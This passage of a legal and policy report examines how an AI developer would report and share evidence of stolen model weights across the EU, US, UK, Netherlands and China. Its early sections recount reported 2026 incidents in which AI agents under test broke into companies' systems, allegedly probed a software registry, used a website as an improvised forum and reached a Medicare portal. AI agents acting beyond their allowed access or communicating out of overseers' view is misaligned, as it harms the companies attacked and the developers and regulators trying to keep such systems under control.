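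The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) could close part of the gap. Once CISA, the federal cyber agency, has a final rule in effect, the law will require companies in critical sectors to report major cyber incidents to the agency within 72 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final rule to May 2026, so a developer should check the rule's current status.

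The proposal would require most companies in 16 sectors to report incidents if they are too large to count as small businesses. AI is not listed as a separate sector, but a large AI developer would probably be covered under information technology. Reportable incidents include a substantial loss of confidentiality, and the theft of a frontier model's weights would almost certainly count as one, even if no one was hurt.

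None of these American laws requires a company to notify a foreign government. Britain, where the stolen model in the example reappears, could not rely on its own law to get a report either. The EU Code's drafters note that Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, so the developer could warn the institute but would not have to.

### What companies reported in 2026

The incidents known to have reached foreign regulators in 2026 involved AI agents that acted outside their developers' control, not stolen weights. They are still early evidence of how the new duties work, because the Code sets the same five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks by a model as for reporting exfiltration.

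OpenAI reported the July attack on Hugging Face to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI had made its role public on 21 July, so the five-day period must have ended by 26 July at the latest. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. A day later, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic, and The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both had briefed the Commission.

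Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found its three cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, when it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs. A deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident gives companies little reason to make such a search. To counter this, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in their own monitoring, police and media reports, social media and research papers.

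Independent security researchers found the next incident. On 11 September they published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. They alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. A week later a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

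The distinction matters because a conversation with officials does not commit the company to providing a written chain of events, a root cause analysis or regular updates. Still, OpenAI may not have broken the rules, since there may have been no serious breach if its own account is right. If the agents tried to exploit the flaw and failed, the episode looks like what the Code calls a near miss, which a company must mention only if it can reasonably be connected to a serious incident.

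Euractiv reported that OpenAI had also not formally reported an episode in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading the duty narrowly, because the one incident it did report was the most serious. That is plausible, but three cases are limited evidence. Earlier in September, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously. On 16 September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour by its models and announced an internal framework for reporting such cases faster.

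The Australian government waited longer for notice of an incident than the Code would have allowed. In June 2026, AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered in August, the government received notice on 10 September, and a hearing followed on 6 October. The notice therefore came between 10 and 40 days after the discovery. Article 55 entitles only European authorities to a report, and the AI Office could pass one on to Australia only under a confidentiality arrangement.

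However, the gap between access and discovery was at least a month and perhaps three, and a shorter reporting deadline would not reduce it. At RubyGems, about four months passed between the agents' activity and its publication. Discovery could take even longer for stolen weights, because a thief who quietly copies a file leaves traces mainly with the developer, whereas agents that attack a company leave traces on its systems and the company may raise the alarm.

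### The AI Office asks for more

In August 2026, the month it gained its enforcement powers, the Commission sent its first requests for information to AI developers. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said the requests had gone to all the main AI companies. But Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) says some providers did not receive one because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

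News reports in October identified OpenAI and Anthropic as the companies the requests concerned. The news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating them. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) relays Euronews' explanation that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. Constantin's outlet had not independently verified this.

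On the same day, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. These topics match her later description of the August requests, so the October reports probably concern the same round of letters rather than a new one.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, this time specifically about the incidents. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing.

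The Commission now wants to know how many incidents there were, which of them affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies have changed since. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. A complete incident report should include most of this information. The AI Office had to ask for it, which suggests that the reports it received were incomplete or covered too few of the incidents.

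Virkkunen's remarks imply that these steps were not yet a formal investigation, although several news outlets called them one. She told the journalists that the first measures are always requests for information and that the Commission could also open investigations. A request can be a simple letter or a binding decision, and Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission had not disclosed which it had used. As of late November 2026, there was no public finding that either company had broken the Act.

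Some critics want the Commission to go further. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, called for the full range of measures, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Its signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check them. This is especially relevant to weight theft, because the AI Office has no independent way to see inside a developer's storage.

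### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

The AI Office's questions involve a legal dispute that no court has yet decided. Developers often test their most capable models for months before release, and several lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to a model during that time.

A plain reading of the EU AI Act strongly supports the view that Article 55 does not yet apply to an unreleased model, however capable or dangerous it may be. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before they go on the market, and Article 3's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

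A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts part of this. The official said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, since the exemption exists to protect research and not to excuse attacks on other companies, although it is less obvious where the Act contains such a rule.

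One possible exception is in Article 2, which does not exempt tests in real-world conditions. An accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, even if the agent breaks into a working company and so reaches the real world. The Act defines it as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data.

The Commission can also point to the word "development". Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. According to the Act's preamble, in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, a provider should also report when the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. Under Recital 97, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The lawyers can answer that recitals help to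 interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and that "development" may refer to further work on a model already on sale.

The Code uses similar language. Its signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it and may find it awkward to argue the opposite, but a voluntary code cannot widen the scope of the Act it is based on.

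For the Hugging Face attack, the Commission may not need to win this argument. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, and Arnold and Llerena describe only the second as unreleased. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in July, the exemption for testing before release would not cover it. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test, but the Code treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model.

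This may be why the July incident looks like an easier case than the next one might be. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026), by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

The gap could be widest for weight theft. A developer's newest unreleased model is often its most capable, and so the most worth stealing. On the lawyers' reading, the Act would not require the developer to report the theft of such a model. On the Commission's reading, the duty depends on an impact on the EU market, and a file sitting unused on a rented Dutch server may not have one. The duty might arise only when someone began offering the stolen model to European customers, and by then the developer could have known about the theft for months.

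## Legal limits on sending the evidence abroad

Laws on what may leave a country still apply when a developer has a duty to report a theft. The EU's incident report causes few problems, because it describes the evidence without attaching it. A foreign prosecutor or examiner needs the evidence itself, and a single disk image from the Californian developer could hold source code, users' names, a lawyer's notes and part of the weights. Different laws apply to each of these, so the developer should split the evidence into separate items and check each one before sending it abroad.

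### The checks in order

This section first covers material that only a government can release. Personal data comes next because the sender needs a legal ground to share it but usually no permit. Trade secrets and legal privilege come last because they belong to the developer, which may choose to give them up for the sake of the case.

| Does the item contain... | Who can clear it | What could go instead | What the substitute costs in proof |
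|---|---|---|---|
| Classified information? | The agency that classified it | An unclassified summary | Nobody can test the source |
| Weights or controlled technical data? | The US government, by licence if one is needed | Hashes, calculated values or a supervised inspection | Hashes miss altered copies; the recipient cannot repeat an inspection at home |
| Data stored in China? | The Chinese authorities | Copies held in other countries | Events inside China stay unproven |
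| Personal data? | The sender, if it has a legal ground | Logs with codes in place of names | The suspect stays anonymous |
| Trade secrets? | The developer | Extracts, under confidentiality terms | The defence can say that the missing parts would have helped it |
| Privileged analysis? | The developer | A plain timeline of facts | Investigators must redo the analysis |

A police force or regulator that forwards the evidence must make its own checks and respect any conditions under which it received the material.

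### Classified material

Private developers cannot classify their own documents, but they may hold classified information if they work for the military or if an intelligence agency has told them who was behind a theft. If an engineer copies that name into the incident timeline, the developer cannot send the timeline until someone removes the name.

In American criminal cases, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 allows a judge to let prosecutors replace a secret document with a summary, provided that the defendant can still defend himself about as well. A Dutch or British judge is not bound by that law and may give little weight to a summary whose source nobody will name. The developer should therefore keep the agency's tip out of the evidence file and prove the same facts from its own logs where it can.

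### The US position on closed weights

From January 2025 to November 2026, US export regulations contained an entry specifically for model weights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, it covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it.

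The entry stayed in the regulations for the next year and a half. The congressional watchdog GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the announcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised that the weights control therefore remained legally in effect, and noted that the government has five years to pursue a violation. A developer that sent weights to a foreign laboratory without a licence in that period could in theory be penalised, though the chance of that now looks very small.

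The department formally withdrew the rule on 19 November 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removed the entry for weights and a related provision that extended it to some models made abroad. The text of the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the government never enforced the old one.

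As of early December 2026, no entry on the US control list specifically covers closed weights. They most likely fall into the residual class of goods and information that the regulations cover but do not list. Companies can send such items to most countries without a licence, but not to embargoed countries, blacklisted parties or certain military users. The Californian developer could therefore probably send its weights to the Dutch police without a licence. The risk that someone would steal the extra copy is now a stronger reason not to send them than export law is.

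### What the June 2026 order shows

The government can still restrict one company's models overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The government did not at first disclose its security concern, which turned out to be what the letter calls a narrow jailbreak finding, meaning a way around the models' safeguards.

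Two weeks later the department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the models no longer needed an export licence. But the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, had reserved the right to adjust the requirements if circumstances changed.

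The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for something that may not require one under the published rules. According to an article in Just Security, the government can send such a letter privately and did not publish this one. The head of the department's export bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

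The order's legal basis is disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but calls its use against every foreign person in every country unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. Four members of Congress wrote to ask for the criteria and technical evaluations behind the order, and whether other developers would receive one (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). The department has since withdrawn the order, so a court is less likely to settle the question.

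A developer sending evidence of a theft must therefore check its own correspondence with the government as well as the published list. A Dutch prosecutor who reads the American regulations cannot know that a private letter exists. A theft may make such a letter more likely, since a model that criminals or a foreign state have just stolen is an obvious candidate for emergency restrictions. The letter could arrive when the developer has sent only part of its evidence.

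The June exemption named particular recipients and covered their foreign employees, and the department granted it within two weeks. A developer under a similar order could likewise ask for an exemption that names the foreign police laboratory. An ordinary licence application may take up to 90 days, but the first report to the AI Office is due within five days. The developer can still file that report on time if its description of the evidence contains no controlled information.

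### Inspection without sending the weights

Inviting the foreign examiner to California can still involve an export, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog applies this rule to the June order and distinguishes employees who handle the weights from people who only use the model. It suggests that recent regulations do not treat use alone as a release.

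It is also unclear whether export controls cover remote testing. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export bureau said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Mayer Brown notes that the June order was based on the opposite view, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access. The bill has not passed, but the bureau claims some of that power for advanced chips in its November rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the authority for all of it.

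While no order is in force, a Dutch examiner could probably test the model in California or remotely. If a new order resembled the June one, he should get an exemption before doing either. Alternatively, an American employee could run the examiner's tests and send back only the scores. The foreign court would then have to trust an employee of the victim, or of a laboratory that the victim chose. The examiner could reduce that problem by supplying several models for comparison, including unrelated ones, without revealing which is the suspect.

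Encryption can save time while a licence is pending. Under US rules, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if strong encryption protects it from end to end and nobody abroad receives the key, although companies may not use this exemption to store data in China, Russia and some other countries. The developer could deposit an encrypted copy of its evidence with a Dutch notary on the first day and release the key once it has the licence, but nobody abroad could examine the evidence until then.

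### Logs, architecture and the attacker's tools

The regulations define "technology" broadly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Access logs and network records are very unlikely to count unless someone has pasted technical details into them. A record that an account opened a file at 02:14, or that a terabyte went to a Dutch address, does not help anyone build or run a controlled item.

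Logs of conversations with the model are riskier to send. The developer might want to use them to rebut a claim that the suspect model was only distilled from the original model's answers. But an article in Just Security warns that frontier models can probably generate information controlled under US arms-export or dual-use rules, such as code for a missile guidance system or plans for an advanced radar. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the definition of technology arguably also covers model outputs that help with cyberattacks. A log of millions of answers could contain a few such passages, and a keyword search would not find them all. The developer can instead send only the number and timing of each account's queries, which would show whether anyone had collected enough answers for distillation, but not what they had asked about.

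It is harder to judge whether architecture documents need a licence. Information counts as "technology" only in relation to another item, and Mayer Brown notes that the June letter never identified the items for which Anthropic's models were supposed to be necessary. Now that the entry for weights is gone, a description of a model's layers can probably be sent to the Netherlands without a licence. That could change if a new letter treated the model itself as the controlled item, because a document explaining how to build it would then fit the definition well. The control list covers advanced chip technology directly, so papers like those Linwei Ding took from Google should not go abroad before an export lawyer has read them.

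Memory images may also contain the attacker's tools, and the United States restricts exports of some software for breaking into computers. The rules make an exception for sharing information needed to respond to a cyber incident, but only with people responsible for repairing the damage, which may not include prosecutors. A broader exception for cybersecurity items would probably cover a transfer to Dutch or British police, but the developer should record which exception it relied on. If in doubt, it can send only the tools' hashes, but foreign police could not learn from them how the tools work.

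### Personal data and Article 48

Some of the evidence has to be sent to California. The Dutch hosting company holds the rental records, which include the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses. An American court might order the company to hand them over. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an order from a foreign court or authority to disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty.

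Article 48 leaves the regulation's other grounds for transfer intact, so it is not a complete ban. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, finalised its guidelines on the article in June 2025. A company that receives a foreign order needs both a legal basis for disclosing the data, under Article 6, and a ground for sending them outside the EU, under the regulation's chapter on transfers. A treaty can supply both. If no suitable treaty exists, the company may look for another basis and ground, but only case by case and within narrow limits.

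In earlier guidelines, the Board advised companies to generally refuse direct requests where a treaty exists and refer the foreign authority to that treaty. The United States has such agreements with the EU and the Netherlands. The Dutch host should therefore preserve the records, decline to answer the American court directly and wait for a demand from the Dutch authorities. Breaking the transfer rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so few hosting companies would take that risk to help with someone else's investigation.

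A developer with an office in Amsterdam cannot avoid the problem by asking that office for the data. Under the final guidelines, if an American authority approaches a parent company and the parent asks its European subsidiary for the data, the subsidiary still needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer.

Article 48 does not apply when the developer itself asks the host for help, because the developer is not a public authority, but the general rules on transfers still apply. The most promising ground for a transfer is the exception for occasional transfers that are necessary for legal claims. The Board recommends sending anonymous data first, then data with codes in place of names, and identifiable data only if the claim cannot succeed without it. A coded record could still show that one customer rented the server, received about a terabyte and wiped the disk two days later. The police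 would eventually need the name, but the coded record could help them justify a formal request for it.

The codes that replace internet addresses should be random. Hashing the addresses instead would hide very little, because IPv4, the older and still common type of address, has only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A computer that calculates 100 million hashes per second could try them all in 43 seconds. With random codes, only the holder of the key can restore the addresses. The host would have to preserve that key as carefully as the logs, or nobody could identify the suspect.

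American law also limits what the developer may send. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that offer communication or storage services to the public from giving the contents of users' messages to foreign police. It is not settled how far this covers conversations with a chatbot. The Act has an exception for disclosures necessary to protect the company's own rights or property, which a developer whose weights have been stolen could plausibly invoke. The exception would be a weak justification for sending conversations unrelated to the theft.

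### Evidence stored in China

If the company that received the weights were in China, its records would be the best proof of what it did with them, but Chinese law would make those records very hard to obtain. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same ban to personal information. In criminal cases, a 2018 law on international judicial assistance bars people in China from providing evidence abroad without consent, and bars foreign bodies from conducting criminal proceedings on Chinese territory.

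These laws also apply to companies that want to help. A Chinese cloud company that helped the FBI without approval could be fined up to 5 million yuan (roughly $700,000) in serious cases and lose its business licence. Even a Chinese developer whose weights were stolen by someone in California would need approval before giving its server logs to the American police.

Alternatives that work in other countries are unreliable in China. The Data Security Law defines data as any record of information, so a summary or even a list of hashes might count. An on-site inspection also needs consent. Passing the data to a private company abroad is not clearly a transfer to a judicial body, but it looks like evasion if the sender knows the company will use the data in court. Other Chinese rules on data exports may also apply.

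American judges can order a company to produce the evidence anyway. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. United States District Court* (1987), which involved a similar French law, the Supreme Court held that such laws do not remove an American court's power to demand documents. Judges weigh the interests of both countries and may penalise a party that refuses. This puts pressure on a Chinese company that is being sued and has assets in the United States, but little on one that has neither assets nor customers there.

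The ban covers data stored in China, so investigators should look for copies elsewhere. A Chinese company may rent servers in Singapore, and its payment to the Dutch host passed through banks. Records from those servers and banks might establish that the company bought access to the Dutch host's server. They would probably not show who inside the company knew that the file was stolen. A similar gap in the evidence led the judge to acquit Ding of espionage.

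### Trade secrets and what confidentiality terms can repair

The developer may lawfully send its own secrets abroad, but it could lose its rights in them by doing so carelessly. In the United States and the EU, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data a chemical company had given to a regulator, the US Supreme Court stated that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to protect it loses the property right. If a developer emailed its training methods to a foreign agency without any agreement, the thief's lawyers might cite that case to argue that the methods were no longer a trade secret.

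Giving evidence to American prosecutors is safer than giving it to foreign authorities. Under a 2016 federal law, an owner who gives information about a trade secret to the US government or a court for a trade-secret prosecution does not waive protection unless the owner expressly agrees to the waiver. The law does not mention foreign governments, so the developer needs a written promise from a foreign authority before sending it anything. The promise should specify who may read the material, whether the authority may pass it on, and what happens if someone requests the material under a freedom-of-information law.

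Once a case reaches court, a judge can issue a protective order that restricts who may see the evidence and how they may use it. In American civil cases, these orders sometimes reserve the most sensitive documents for outside lawyers and experts. EU courts have less freedom, because the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets requires that at least one person from each side have access, along with the lawyers. If the developer sued in the Netherlands over its stolen model, someone from the accused company could therefore read the evidence.

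A protective order helps to show that the owner took reasonable steps to keep its information secret, and the judge can punish anyone within the court's jurisdiction who breaks it. But the judge cannot punish a foreign ministry, and no court can undo the disclosure once a competitor has read the material. Some secrets are therefore not worth sending under any terms. The developer can disclose only the training order of the Wikipedia articles, as Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest, and accept a test that uses less data. It can also black out parts of a document, but the defence will ask what they contain, and in a criminal trial the judge may exclude evidence that the defendant cannot properly challenge.

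### Privileged analysis

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and American law gives similar protection to material prepared for a lawsuit. After a theft, lawyers often hire the outside investigators themselves, hoping this protection will cover the investigators' report, but it does not always do so. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach to customers who were suing the bank. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report for business reasons even without a lawsuit.

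A developer can lose privilege over a report by sharing it. In *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court covering California held that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government waives the privilege against everyone else, even under a confidentiality agreement. Disclosure to a Dutch prosecutor or the AI Office would probably have the same effect. Customers whose conversations were stolen along with the weights could then demand the report and use its criticisms against the developer.

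English courts allow a company to share a privileged document for a limited purpose without giving up the privilege in general. But the developer's customers would probably sue in California, where a judge might not accept that a disclosure in London was limited.

Federal judges can order that a disclosure in a case before them does not waive privilege in other American proceedings. Such an order does not bind foreign courts, and the developer cannot get one until there is a case. Keeping two documents from the first day works better. The engineers write a factual timeline with the logs attached, which can go to any authority that passes the other checks. The lawyers keep a separate analysis of who was at fault and what the company may owe. Privilege never covered the underlying facts, so the developer gives up little by sending the timeline. Foreign investigators must then work out for themselves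 how the thief got in, which may take weeks if the logs are incomplete. Their conclusions may also carry more weight in court than those of a victim that could itself be liable.

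## Legal assistance and other criminal-justice routes

The developer can decide what to do with its own logs, but only the Dutch authorities can force a Dutch hosting company to hand over a disk or a customer's name. An American prosecutor who wants the disk as evidence usually has to ask the Dutch state for it through mutual legal assistance. The developer cannot make this request itself, so it must first persuade a prosecutor that the case deserves one.

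### How a request travels

In the example, a federal prosecutor in San Francisco already has network records showing that about a terabyte went to a Dutch address. The request for the rest of the evidence would go through six steps:

1. The prosecutor drafts a request that describes the suspected crime, the facts so far, the evidence wanted and its relevance to the case. It can ask for special handling, such as copying the server's memory before anyone switches it off.
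2. The Office of International Affairs at the US Department of Justice, the American "central authority" for such requests, checks the draft against the treaty and sends it.
3. The Dutch central authority, in the Ministry of Justice and Security, checks whether the treaty and Dutch law allow the Netherlands to help.
4. A Dutch prosecutor takes over the request and, for more intrusive measures, asks an investigating judge for permission.
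5. The police serve the order on the hosting company, copy the disk and collect the rental records.
6. The Dutch authorities send the evidence to the United States, with a chain-of-custody record that an American court can rely on.

A request can wait in a queue at every step, and an official who finds it vague can send it back with questions. This is a particular risk in AI cases because an official may not see why a list of file hashes matters, so the request should explain in plain words what model weights are and what a thief can do with them. Translation can also cause delay. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2022) describes inaccurate or costly translations as "a chronic complaint".

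The developer's engineers should help write the technical part of the request, but they should include as few secrets as possible. Officials in two countries will read it, and the suspect's lawyers may eventually read it too.

### How long it takes

The best-known estimate of how long legal assistance takes comes from a review group appointed by President Obama, which found in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. In 2014, the committee that oversees the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, the main treaty in this field, reported that response times of six to 24 months appeared to be normal. The European Commission also cited an average of ten months in 2018, when it proposed a faster system for the EU.

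These figures are old, and more recent averages are hard to find. The 2013 estimate also describes requests to the United States, which receives many because so many large internet companies are American. An American request to the Netherlands about a single server could be much quicker, but there seems to be no published average for such requests.

If the prosecutor's request left San Francisco on 1 April and took ten months, the disk image would not arrive until around 1 February the following year, and the thief could have wiped the server on 2 April. According to the Council of Europe's report, mutual assistance is not always an efficient way to obtain such volatile evidence.

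Governments are trying to speed up requests for legal assistance. The UK government (2026) has published the text of a new protocol to an older European treaty on mutual assistance. The protocol covers sending requests electronically and could help British and Dutch prosecutors exchange them, but the United States is not a party to the treaty.

### Dual criminality

Many states will help, or will take coercive measures such as searches, only if the conduct would also be a crime under their own law. They compare the conduct, not the name of the offence, so Dutch authorities, for example, don't need a specific law against "theft of model weights" to help.

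Theft by an outsider easily passes this test, because the Budapest Convention requires its parties, including the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, to make it a crime to break into a computer system.

An insider's conduct is harder to match to an offence, because he may have had permission to open the files. Since 2019, Dutch law has made it a crime to copy non-public data from a computer without the right to do so, which can cover an employee with lawful access. English law has no equivalent offence of stealing information. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), which concerned a student who had obtained an exam paper, the court held that confidential information is not property that can be stolen. If an insider copied weights he was allowed to open, British prosecutors might have to rely on another offence, such as fraud by abuse of position.

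A request about distillation would be weaker still, because the American prosecutor would need evidence of more than a breach of contract, such as fraud in opening the accounts. This gives the operator of the British interface another reason to claim he only distilled the model. If British officials believed him, they might reject the request before anyone compared the weights.

### Refusal and limits on use

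Under the Budapest Convention, a state may refuse a request that concerns a political offence or that would harm its sovereignty, security or other essential interests. Many bilateral treaties have similar exceptions. A state may also postpone its help to protect its own investigation, which it may not want to explain to the requesting state.

The choice of charge can affect whether another state grants a request for legal assistance. That state may treat the matter as political if the request alleges that someone stole weights for a foreign government, whereas breaking into a computer looks like ordinary crime. It is safer to leave the foreign government out if the prosecutor can prove the case without naming it. This won't help if the state receiving the request is responsible for the theft.

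The Dutch authorities can also attach conditions to the evidence. A 2003 agreement between the EU and the United States allows the receiving state to use evidence in its own criminal cases and related proceedings, and to prevent an immediate and serious threat to public security. Most other uses need the sending state's consent, unless the evidence has already become public in court. The FBI could therefore use the Dutch records to stop an attack, but giving the developer a copy of the disk for a private lawsuit would probably need Dutch consent, even though the stolen file belongs to the developer.

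### Faster tools

Several other tools can save time, but most are open only to the authorities of certain countries.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it does | Speed | Weakness in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Authorities in countries that have joined the Budapest Convention | Freezes data without handing them over | Contact points work day and night | Does not reach the country that refuses to cooperate |
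| Unsolicited information | The same authorities | Tells another country about a crime or a lead | As fast as the sender chooses | The sender may restrict its use |
| Joint investigation team | Countries that agree to form one | Lets members share evidence without a new request each time | Depends on how soon they agree | Each country needs a reason to join |
| CLOUD Act warrant | American authorities | Obtains data that a provider under US jurisdiction controls, even if stored abroad | Set by the warrant | Does not reach a purely Dutch host |
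| Order under a CLOUD Act agreement | Authorities in the United States and its partner countries | Goes directly to a provider in the other country | Set by the order | American orders cannot target people in Britain |
| e-Evidence order | Authorities in EU countries except Denmark | Goes directly to a provider's representative in another EU country | Ten days, or eight hours in an emergency | American and British prosecutors cannot use it |

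### Freezing the data and passing on leads

The first step should be a preservation request. Every party to the Budapest Convention must have a contact point that other parties can reach at any hour. On the day the developer reports the theft, the American contact point could ask its Dutch counterpart to have the server's data preserved.

Under Article 29 of the Convention, the freeze lasts at least 60 days. The prosecutor only has to send the formal request for the evidence in that time, and the data then stay frozen until the Dutch authorities decide on the request. A state generally cannot require dual criminality before preserving data in a hacking case. This makes preservation the most useful of the fast tools for weight theft, because it keeps the data safe while the prosecutor settles the harder legal questions.

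The network is large but incomplete. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) counted 82 parties in June 2026, while South Korea and Malaysia had been invited but had not yet joined. China and Russia are not parties. The contact points also have different powers. The Council of Europe describes a workshop on emergency requests that found significant variations between countries, so a message may reach an office that can act at once or one that has to find somebody else who can.

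Article 26 of the Convention allows authorities to send information without being asked. If the FBI found messages on a suspect's laptop advertising the British interface, it could immediately tell the British police, who might otherwise never have known to ask. It could also ask them to keep the information confidential or use it only under certain conditions.

Only authorities can use Article 26, and they may share only what they have learned in their own investigations, so it does not help if the developer keeps an incident to itself, as OpenAI did in 2023. Sharing is also voluntary. Even a useful tip may not be in a form that a court accepts, so the British police would often have to follow it with a formal request for the underlying records.

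### Investigating together

If the theft involves crimes in several countries, the authorities can set up a joint investigation team. The 2003 agreement allows the United States and EU countries to do this. A team suits the example well, since the Dutch could investigate the rented server while the Americans investigated the intrusion.

Under the Second Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which is not yet in force, the members of a joint investigation team agree in advance on its purpose, its duration and the rules for using evidence (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Second Additional Protocol To The Convention on Cybercrime on Enhanced Co-operation*, 2022). An American member who needed a search in Amsterdam could ask the Dutch members to arrange it under Dutch law, without submitting a separate request for legal assistance.

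Unless the team's agreement sets its own rules, the text requires members to get consent before using shared evidence in a case about a different crime. But they do not need consent when their country's fundamental legal principles require them to disclose the evidence to protect an accused person's rights. If a developer gave the FBI its secret test prompts for the team to use, a Dutch court could therefore order their disclosure to the defence, which is another reason for the developer to hold half of them back.

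### Orders sent straight to companies

The CLOUD Act, an American law from 2018, confirms that a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction must obey an American warrant for data it controls, wherever it stores them. If the thief had rented his Dutch server from Amazon, the prosecutor could have served the warrant on Amazon in the United States, though obeying it could have conflicted with Article 48 of the GDPR. The Act would not cover a Dutch-owned host that does no business in the United States.

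The Act also allows the US government to make agreements that let other countries' authorities send orders directly to American providers. The first two were with Britain, in force since October 2022, and Australia, in force since January 2024. They remove the legal barrier that normally stops American providers from giving the contents of users' messages to foreign police.

The British agreement would help the British police more than the American prosecutor. It does not allow American orders to target anyone in Britain, so the prosecutor could not use it against the operator of the interface there. The British police could use it to order an American company to hand over the operator's emails or cloud files, unless he was a US citizen or resident.

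The crime must also carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. The basic British offence of unauthorised access to a computer carries a maximum of only two, or five if the hacker meant to commit a further serious offence. British investigators would therefore need to consider which offence applies before drafting the order.

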